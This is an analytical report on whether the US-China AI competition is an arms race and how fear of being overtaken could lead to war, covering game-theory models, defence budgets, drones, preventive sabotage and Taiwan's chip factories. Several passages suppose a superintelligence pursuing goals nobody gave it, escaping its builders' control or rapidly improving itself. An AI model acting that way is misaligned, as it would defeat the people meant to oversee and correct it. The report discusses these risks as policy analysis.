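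In an AI arms race, countries could lose control of the technology itself, a risk with no close counterpart in earlier arms races. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a superintelligence might pursue goals that nobody gave it. Racing makes loss of control more likely by leaving less time for alignment research and drawing researchers away from it. It also encourages secrecy, so one country may not learn of a danger that another has already found.

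Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who want to race usually assume superintelligence could overwhelm any army, which is also a reason to fear building it. A country that lost control of such a system would be helpless against it. Even if the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow their own government. This argument applies only to those who expect superintelligence to be that powerful, not to a government that wants better AI for its economy or a modest military edge.

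*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this measure, a state that slows down to work on safety falls behind, so both cut safety to the minimum. But the result depends on leaving out the losses from a disaster that would hurt both states, which are the main reason for restraint.

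Katzke and Futerman argue that the race becomes a trust dilemma once states count the risk of a shared disaster, so each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too. That low threshold depends on the payoffs, and would rise to 50 per cent if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds conditions in which self-interest alone would lead countries to accept a moratorium. A trust dilemma is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, but each government still needs some way to check what the other is doing.

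### The case for racing

If one country stops, others may continue. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example that supports it. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, building it is the better choice for the United States, even though it exposes all of humanity to a 10 per cent risk.

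In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead, slowing down at the critical moment to make its systems safe. It could then use its strong position to negotiate international safety rules. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, because a leader with a close rival has to take more risks to stay ahead. With enmity at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 70 to 40 per cent when team A's lead grows from 0.3 to 0.6.

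But a country that tries to gain a lead may not get one. If its rival speeds up in response or steals its work, both countries move faster and the gap stays the same. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which a country that believes its own AI would be safer has an extra reason to build it first. If both countries believe this about themselves, they will race each other to build it.

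The leading country must also be willing to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would, because the Trump administration has promised global dominance in AI but shown little concern about alignment. They also question whether China would wait while its rival built such a powerful system. They recommend sharing safety research instead, since no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Such sharing makes the other side safer without requiring a lead, although some safety research may also help a rival build more capable systems.

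The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She argues that the most dangerous time is the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. Governments don't yet know what their rivals can do, so they are more likely to misjudge them. Faster development would shorten this period. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate crises and see how an opponent might interpret a blockade or a troop movement, which could make wars caused by misunderstanding less likely.

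Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can see enough of each other's progress, through published test results or the amount of computing power in use, to update their expectations. She accepts that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. A race gives both countries a reason to hide their work, so it may remove the openness her argument needs. She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade. If those people are right, the uncertain period will be shorter even without hurrying, so there is less to gain by it.

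Faster development could also make the last stage of a race more dangerous. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness is safer while luck largely determines the outcome, but riskier once a small advantage is likely to decide it. Kreps's historical example, the early nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, is better evidence for openness than for speed. American planners in the late 1950s wrongly believed the Soviets were ahead, and an accurate count of Soviet missiles would have reassured them. Building missiles faster only widened the American lead.

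## What the evidence shows about an AI arms race today

American officials describe their competition with China over AI as an arms race. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Congress for $58.5 billion for AI and military command systems in its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), partly "to win the AI arms race". The phrase covers several competitions. Armies are competing to build autonomous weapons and software that helps commanders make decisions, while companies are competing over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

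### Scharre's case against the term

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that there was no AI arms race. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which two or more countries of roughly equal strength increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. The increases must result from their rivalry rather than domestic politics. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 to 25 per cent.

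Scharre accepted that the United States and China were close enough rivals for an arms race, but thought they spent too little on military AI for their competition to count as one. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research in the 2020 American defence budget, or 0.7 per cent of the total. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent. He called the contest an "adoption competition" and said the military that makes better use of the technology will win.

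He preferred to call the situation a security dilemma, but he didn't think it was harmless. In a 2019 article summarised by CNAS, an American think tank, he argued that believing in a race could push countries into using unsafe AI. Armies already skip tests when they are in a hurry. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem then caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Fear of a rival would add to such pressure.

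### Autonomous weapons

The war in Ukraine gave armies a practical reason to put AI in drones. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio, so the enemy can make it miss by jamming the signal. If the drone carries image-recognition software, the pilot can choose a target and the drone will keep following it after the signal fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another American think tank, reported in 2025 that this could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. These figures are estimates from the field, not results from a controlled trial. Russia and Ukraine also steer drones through long fibre-optic cables, which defeats jamming without AI.

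American officials say they want to copy Ukraine's speed as well as its weapons. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told reporters that drones and the defences against them now change within weeks (DefenseScoop, *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, 2026). In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he hopes to establish by October 2027. The department still needs Congress to pass legislation for it (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two weeks later Hegseth spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack drones this year and millions in later years (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026).

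China displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft at a military parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade is good evidence of what Chinese leaders want other countries to believe, but much weaker evidence of how many of these machines China has or how well they work.

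### Decision support and targeting

Commanders use AI to combine reports from satellites, drones and other sensors, pick out possible targets and decide which weapon should attack each one. The United States has the Maven Smart System for this, and Ukraine has Delta. The US budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network that connects sensors to weapons.

All sides used AI in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). American and Israeli forces used it to track their own units and potential targets, and Iran used it to track tankers and American helicopters. According to the commentary, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about 360 a day. That figure gives an idea of the campaign's speed, but not of how much AI contributed to it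 or how often the software was wrong.

The best public evidence on China comes from the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) requests to suppliers. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests, then read many of them and checked the translations against the Chinese originals.

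The PLA wanted software to predict political crises from news and social media, and to match intelligence reports with the locations of targets. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many other requests were for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. Probasco and colleagues also report that the PLA hopes decision software will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, which would be a reason to buy it even without a rival.

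Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they look more like experiments than a mass build-up. None was for a major weapons system. The study covers only unclassified documents, and a request doesn't show that the PLA ever received a working product. Probasco and colleagues left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later research, so their findings cover decision support better than drones. The findings are hard to check because the documents are no longer online and the researchers chose not to cite such sensitive material individually.

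The 9,000 requests don't show how fast China's efforts are growing, either. An earlier study by CSET, the Georgetown University centre where all three researchers work, examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020, but signed contracts and requests aren't directly comparable.

### Is the spending unusually fast?

Much of the proposed American spending may never happen. The administration put most of its new AI and drone spending into a separate $350 billion package, which it wants Congress to pass through reconciliation. That procedure lets the Senate approve a budget bill by a simple majority. The table separates this package from the rest of the request. The figures come from the department's overview book, except the 2026 drone figure, which DefenseScoop reported.

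| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Part that needs reconciliation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and defences against them | $16.5bn (requested) | $74.6bn | $53.6bn | $21.0bn |
| AI and joint command systems | no comparable figure | $58.5bn | $46.0bn | $12.5bn |
| Whole department | $1,009bn | $1,450bn | $350bn | $1,100bn |

In September, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Congress had not moved forward with the reconciliation request and had given the department a temporary budget until 11 December. President Trump asked for the $350 billion again on 12 November (Rainey, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, 2026). A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

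The gap is widest for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that tests drones. It received $225.9 million in 2026, and the administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says this would apparently be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would add $3 billion for the group's work, a small fraction of the request but about 13 times what the group received in 2026.

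Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that the department might give up some expensive weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones if budget reconciliation failed (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

Not all of the $53.6 billion for drones is spending on AI. Oliverio's breakdown includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them and $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, but only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy".

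Scharre's argument that AI spending is too small to matter would therefore be hard to maintain if Congress approved the reconciliation money. Without that money, AI and joint command systems would receive $12.5 billion, or about 1.1 per cent of the budget, close to the share he gave Rodriguez. With it, they would receive 4 per cent. The two big reconciliation items, for drones and for AI computing, come to almost $100 billion, more than a fifth of the proposed increase.

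Spending can also grow fast while remaining a small share of the total. A rise from $5 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2027 would be growth of about 14 per cent a year, before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because the 2020 figure covers only research and the 2027 figure includes command systems.

Wallace's test, however, applies to all military spending. The American total rose by 17 per cent between 2025 and 2026, and the full request would raise it by another 44 per cent. The Senate committee's bill, which leaves out military construction, provides $1,073 billion, only 6 per cent more than the 2026 total. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes this as the largest annual defence budget of its type in American history, adjusted for inflation. Its share of national income, however,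 is 3.22 per cent, well below the Cold War average.

In recent years the Chinese government has announced increases in military spending of about 7 per cent a year, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for an arms race. Many foreign analysts think China spends more than it admits, but Wallace's test uses the growth rate rather than the total. China publishes no total for its spending on military AI. On the available figures, American spending has recently grown at the pace of an arms race, but there is no good evidence that Chinese spending has.

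### Is each side responding to the other?

The American and Chinese militaries clearly watch each other. The Senate committee names China first among the adversaries it cites to justify its bill. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 articles that Chinese officers, engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. Many of the writers feared that the PLA was behind in AI, and they saw the technology as a chance to catch up with the American military or overtake it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes how the PLA is turning to civilian AI companies for the same purpose.

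Rivalry with China only partly explains the American increase. The Senate committee also wants to rebuild munitions stocks and apply the lessons of recent wars, and American officials justify their drone programmes mainly by pointing to Ukraine. The total seems to have come more from the president than from a military plan. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reproduces Trump's January announcement that he had decided on $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. Todd Harrison, a budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, said in *Trump $1.5 Trillion Defense Plan Draws Rare Republican Pushback* that the Pentagon didn't appear to have a complete plan for the money.

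The military competition is therefore still better described as a "security dilemma" than an "arms race". Each side wants AI partly because of what the other might do with it, but we can't yet see each side's spending pushing up the other's. Drones come closest to an arms race, and the case for calling them one would be much stronger if China placed a large order or a reconciliation bill passed.

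### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Chinese policy mostly supports this conclusion. In 2017 the government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on getting industry, public services and consumers to use AI. AI Frontiers reports that in its latest five-year plan, the government promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve global leadership. But a government can want to lead in useful products without trying to build a system that could overpower its rivals.

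Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in these plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, spoke in September 2025 of going beyond AGI to superintelligence. American companies have similar goals, so the two countries differ mainly in what their governments support. The Chinese government could also change its policy quickly or run a secret project.

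Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that talk of an AI race could start one. In a 2018 paper, he and Stephen Cave pointed out that this language can be dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes countries less willing to cooperate. His *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence. If American leaders act as though it is, Chinese leaders may conclude that the United States is seeking a decisive advantage and start racing in response.

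American statements and spending plans give Chinese leaders reasons to draw that conclusion. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. They also quote Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The 2027 request includes $46 billion for AI computing, under the name AI Arsenal. According to DefenseScoop, the money would pay for data centres and AI supercomputers. The budget book states that the AI Arsenal will secure "a permanent strategic advantage". It does not describe the AI Arsenal as a superintelligence project, but a cautious Chinese official might well plan as if it were one.

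Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe how China would have behaved if Americans had spoken differently. American rhetoric can't be the only cause of China's behavior. Before most American politicians had heard of superintelligence, the Chinese military writers in the CSET study already wanted to overtake the United States. American limits on chip exports to China, which began in 2022, would also have alarmed Chinese leaders however American officials described them. The argument is stronger for frontier AI, where the Chinese government still seems to have a choice to make, than for military AI, where the competition is already under way.

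### Calls to slow down

People at the leading American AI companies have begun asking for limits on their own race. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

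Amodei set out the details in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that would require outside testing and allow the government to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He does not want a general pause. A company would lose little of its lead by waiting if its nearest rival was a year behind, but most of it if the rival was three months behind. A law that applied only to American companies would therefore be easier to accept if China was well behind.

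The political response has been mixed. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, but in November he told Reuters that he didn't mind "guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. David Sacks, one of his advisers, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further than Amodei and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

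By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals. The companies' calls for legislation are still evidence that not everyone involved wants to race, and they fit the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. But a chief executive can ask for a law and keep competing until it passes, and so far the companies have continued to release stronger models.

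## How fear of being overtaken could lead to war

A country that is falling behind in an AI race might attack before its rival becomes too strong. Such an attack is harder to explain than it seems, because war does great damage to both sides. If two governments could foresee how a war would end, they could agree to that outcome in advance and avoid the damage. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what prevents such a deal.

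### The bargain that should exist

Suppose two states, A and B, are arguing over $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight a war that costs each $20 and gives each a 50 per cent chance of taking the full $100. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war.

This range of possible deals exists even when one state is stronger. If A had an 80 per cent chance of winning, it could expect $60 from a war and B could expect nothing, so both could accept a split that gave A between $60 and $100. In general, if A wins with probability p, and war costs the two states shares cA and cB of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB to war. The range is as wide as the combined cost of the war.

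Fearon argues that even when a prize is hard to divide, such as a throne, governments can usually pay compensation or trade one issue for another. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes aren't a separate cause of war, because two states could settle the matter by, for example, tossing a coin. The problem is that neither can trust the other not to fight if it loses.

### When both sides expect to win

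The range of settlements that both states would accept disappears if both are too optimistic about winning a war. If A and B are each certain of victory, each expects $80 from a war and will refuse any settlement that gives it less, but there is only $100 to share.

Rival states could avoid misjudging each other's strength by comparing what they know. But each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so neither can simply believe the other. Telling the truth can also help the rival. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Japanese leaders knew it was stronger than that, but the Russians would not have believed them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prepare.

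The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt applies Fearon's theory to AI in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*. By "takeoff" he means a period in which AI automates research and technology advances much faster than before. He expects governments to have more secrets, and more important ones, during a takeoff. A state with a new weapon may also be unable to demonstrate it without helping its rival respond. For example, a hidden flaw in an enemy's network becomes useless once the enemy knows about it, whereas a missile still works after a public test. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already got into its systems, so both sides could expect to win.

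### When a rival can't promise restraint

War can also happen when neither side has secrets. Suppose A and B have $100 to divide every year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. A's chance of winning is 50 per cent this year but will be 90 per cent from next year. A war still costs each state $20.

If B attacks now, it can expect $480, which is half of $1,000 minus $20. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole $100 this year. Next year, a war over the remaining $900 will be worth only $70 to B, and A will have no reason to offer more than that. Waiting is worth at most $170, so B attacks. Both states would prefer to share equally for ten years, which would give them $500 each, but B has no reason to believe that A will keep sharing once A is stronger. This is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot make a believable promise not to use its future power.

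Better forecasting would not prevent this war, because B attacks on the basis of an accurate forecast. This seriously limits how much AI can help keep the peace by supplying information, which is how it helps most with asteroids.

Fearon points out that a state that is being overtaken may attack even if it doesn't fear an invasion, because of the peace terms it will have to accept later. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where it might have destabilised Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself, but it made the German government more willing to risk one.

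The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If A's chance of winning rose from 50 to 90 per cent in equal steps over nine years, A could give B enough each year to make waiting slightly better than war. A takeoff could make the change much more sudden. Cotton-Barratt also argues that states usually keep their promises because others can punish them later, and nobody could punish a country that had got far enough ahead. He thinks a lasting slowdown in AI would reduce the danger but is warier of a temporary pause, because progress might be more explosive afterwards and some states might keep working in secret.

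A rising state can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of its advantage. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Cotton-Barratt wants governments to agree early about how to share the power that AI brings, as well as the wealth, because many people care about power for its own sake.

The cost of war matters most. In the sudden version of the example, B would wait if it expected a war to cost more than $400, or 40 per cent of everything at stake. The losses from a nuclear war could easily exceed that share, which is the main reason to doubt that a great power would attack another over AI.

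An advantage from striking first could make peace harder to keep even if neither state was growing. Suppose that whichever state attacked first in the original $100 dispute had a 75 per cent chance of winning. Each would then want at least $55 to leave the other alone, but together that comes to $110, more than there is to divide. Fearon doubts that this often rules out every deal. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years.

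Fearon's theory explains why war is possible between sensible governments, but it can't predict when one will start. States nearly always have secrets and can never fully guarantee that they will keep their promises, yet they are usually at peace. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, concludes that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin landed on heads. Cotton-Barratt also stresses causes outside the theory, such as mistakes under stress, national pride, and leaders who would gain from a war while others suffered the harm.

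### From a rival's lead to an attack

A government would attack a rival's AI programme only if its leaders believed the rival was close to a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an advantage would have to arrive suddenly and overcome the nuclear deterrent, because other states could keep up with gradual gains. In a 2025 chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI would provide such an advantage. An AI system might generate a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, train soldiers and settle arguments between departments. He also objects to assuming that an AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere, and racing to build it first would make little sense because we couldn't trust even our own leaders with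 it.

The government would also need some warning. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, China is likely to follow American progress closely, because American projects probably won't be secure enough to stop Chinese spies. But the paper notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could therefore have good information about an American project and still not feel threatened by it.

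*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), sets out the variables that would make a preventive attack more or less likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study suggests that the danger is greatest when leaders believe in powerful AI. This creates an awkward choice for government advisers, because leaders who don't understand AI may ignore the risk of losing control of it, while those who take AI seriously may be more willing to attack a rival.

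If leaders decided to act, they could start with sabotage, such as a cyberattack on a training run. They could also bomb data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman think a limited attack might tempt a government because it would seem less likely to provoke full nuclear retaliation. But such an attack might achieve little, because engineers can repair a damaged system and a company can keep copies of its model in several places. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

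An attack would look worthwhile only if it seemed likely to work well enough. Suppose leaders see a 50 per cent chance that a rival will soon be able to dominate them, and think this would be as bad as nuclear war. An attack that cut this chance to 30 per cent, with a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, would look better than waiting. If an attack with the same risk only cut the chance to 45 per cent, waiting would look better. Leaders would have to guess all these numbers, probably in a hurry.

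Governments seem to attack weapons programmes mainly when the target can't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. It considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. The last two cases are reassuring because the American nuclear monopoly was about as close to a decisive advantage as any country has come, and the United States still chose not to use it to stop its main rivals.

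In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage worries that AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence and build contacts between their armed forces. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computer research, but they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

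### The Manhattan trap and the threat of sabotage

Katzke and Futerman use the possibility of such an attack to argue against racing. They argue that an American project to build superintelligence makes sense only if it would bring a decisive advantage and governments understand this. But China and Russia would also understand it, and would see the project as a threat to their existence. The United States could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not know what was at stake, it could keep the project secret, or its rivals believed they could still win. The first condition contradicts the case for racing, the second is unrealistic for a project that needs enormous data centres, and the third means that the United States might lose.

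This "Manhattan trap" is a strong objection to deliberately racing for military dominance. A commercial race could also become a dangerous military one if companies got close to superintelligence before either government had decided to seek it.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think fear of an attack could help keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a situation in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. Rivals would start with spying and covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to bombing data centres. They also propose building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. In Fearon's terms, MAIM would avoid the commitment problem, because a country that can't get far ahead doesn't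 need to promise restraint.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't believable. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, because an AI project, unlike an unmistakable nuclear launch, may look much the same a month before a breakthrough as it did a year earlier. A country might also gamble on finishing before anyone stopped it.

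These objections are persuasive, and they apply more to bombing than to covert sabotage, which both countries could probably carry out. But covert sabotage is a poor deterrent if the victim can't tell it has happened, and an accident in a data centre could look like an attack. MAIM could therefore cause the kind of crisis it is meant to prevent.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes instead that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead in AI. If this worked, falling behind would be less frightening, so there would be less reason to attack. But better defences against a rival's weapons can also worry the rival, as missile defences do.

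### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the AI chips that Nvidia designs in the United States. America's lead in AI therefore depends heavily on factories less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast.

Because American export limits keep many of the best chips from China, destroying the factories would probably slow American AI more than Chinese AI. A Chinese government that feared being overtaken could do this without attacking American soil, so it might think the risk of nuclear retaliation was lower. Capturing the factories would be less useful, because they need foreign machines, spare parts and skilled engineers to keep working.

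The factories also make a settlement over Taiwan harder to reach. Fearon shows that if controlling a place would make one state much stronger, two states may fight over it even though both would rather divide it. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to demand more, and a costly war followed. American leaders could have a similar fear about any deal that gave China influence over TSMC.

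China also has good reasons not to attack Taiwan. Its own economy uses Taiwanese chips, and the data centres American companies have already built would keep running after an attack. The dispute over Taiwan is much older than the AI race, so chips would probably add to a crisis rather than cause one. Building more chip factories in the United States would make an attack on Taiwan less useful, but it might also give America less reason to defend the island. Brundage warns that if the United States and China had separate chip supplies, they would have less incentive to negotiate.

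### Did past arms races lead to war?

Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre used, tested the link between arms races and war in 1979. He studied 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. But Wallace counted each pair of states separately, so many of his cases came from the two world wars.

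Paul Diehl (1983) combined pairs of countries that fought in the same war and measured military build-ups differently. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up on both sides became wars, and 10 of the 13 wars in his sample began without such a build-up. Susan Sample (1997) extended the data to 1993 and again found that build-ups made war more likely, but the pattern among great powers seems to have been much weaker after 1945, when many of them had nuclear weapons.

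Rivalry could explain much of the link, because bitter rivals are more likely both to race and to fight. Suppose the chance of war is 40 per cent for bitter rivals and 5 per cent for other pairs of states, whether or not they race. If bitter rivals make up 80 per cent of the pairs that race but 10 per cent of those that don't, 33 per cent of the racing pairs would fight, and 8.5 per cent of the rest. Racing would seem to make war almost four times as likely, even though it had no effect.

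Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) dealt with this problem by comparing rivals with one another. They also looked for arms races directly, because starting from disputes would leave out races that ended without one. Rivals that raced were still more likely to have disputes and wars than rivals that didn't. In 2011 Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that the link between arms races and war depended on an existing rivalry.

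Arms races between rivals therefore probably add some danger, but none of these studies can show how much. A government may build weapons because it already expects a war, in which case the race is partly a result of the danger. Nuclear-armed great powers have also fought each other so rarely that there is little evidence about the countries that matter most here.

### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

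China and the United States could also end up fighting each other because of someone else's war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, by Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, estimates this risk by multiplying the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers back opposite sides, the chance that their involvement escalates, and the chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail.

The paper doesn't put numbers on these factors, but an invented example shows why the last one matters. Suppose 20 smaller wars start in a decade, great powers take opposite sides in a quarter of them, and a fifth of those produce a dangerous crisis, which makes one such crisis per decade. If diplomats calm 95 per cent of these crises, the chance of a great-power war is about 5 per cent per decade. If they calm 90 per cent, the chance rises to about 10 per cent.

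The superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of wars during the Cold War, but none led to a direct war between them. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to good crisis management as well as luck. Leaders usually had hours to decide, could talk to each other and understood each other's nuclear limits. Their count of zero is too reassuring, though, because American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea.

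The most worrying current case in the paper is Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, where Chinese ships have confronted Philippine vessels. The United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines, so a deadly incident could draw it in. AI could make such a crisis worse if an autonomous vessel misidentified a target or fake videos spread before officials could check them, but AI could also provide earlier warnings. A great power can even keep a conflict limited by fighting through others, as Russia did by supporting separatists in eastern Ukraine until it invaded openly in 2022. According to the paper, AI will probably raise the danger, but perhaps not by much.

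### The case for doubt

In a 2025 article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, Burdette and three colleagues at RAND conclude that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight add protection. These restraints work better against some of the dangers than others.

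AI might give a state such a large advantage that its leaders see new opportunities for conquest. Nuclear deterrence is a strong protection against this, as long as the weaker state could still retaliate. It also protects against preventive attacks by a state that is falling behind, although a government that expects to lose its deterrent soon has less reason to wait.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war slightly more attractive by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic cost or increasing the political benefits. In its test of Russian public opinion, robotic weapons had no significant effect on support for a military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence.

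Fearon's $100 example shows how lower costs could combine with overconfidence to prevent a deal. Suppose each state thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning the $100 in a war. If fighting costs each of them $20, each expects to gain $40, so they can still agree on an equal split. If robots reduce the cost to $5, each expects $55, and no split can give both that much. But robots wouldn't reduce the harm of losing a city, so the danger is greater for a war that both sides expect to stay limited.

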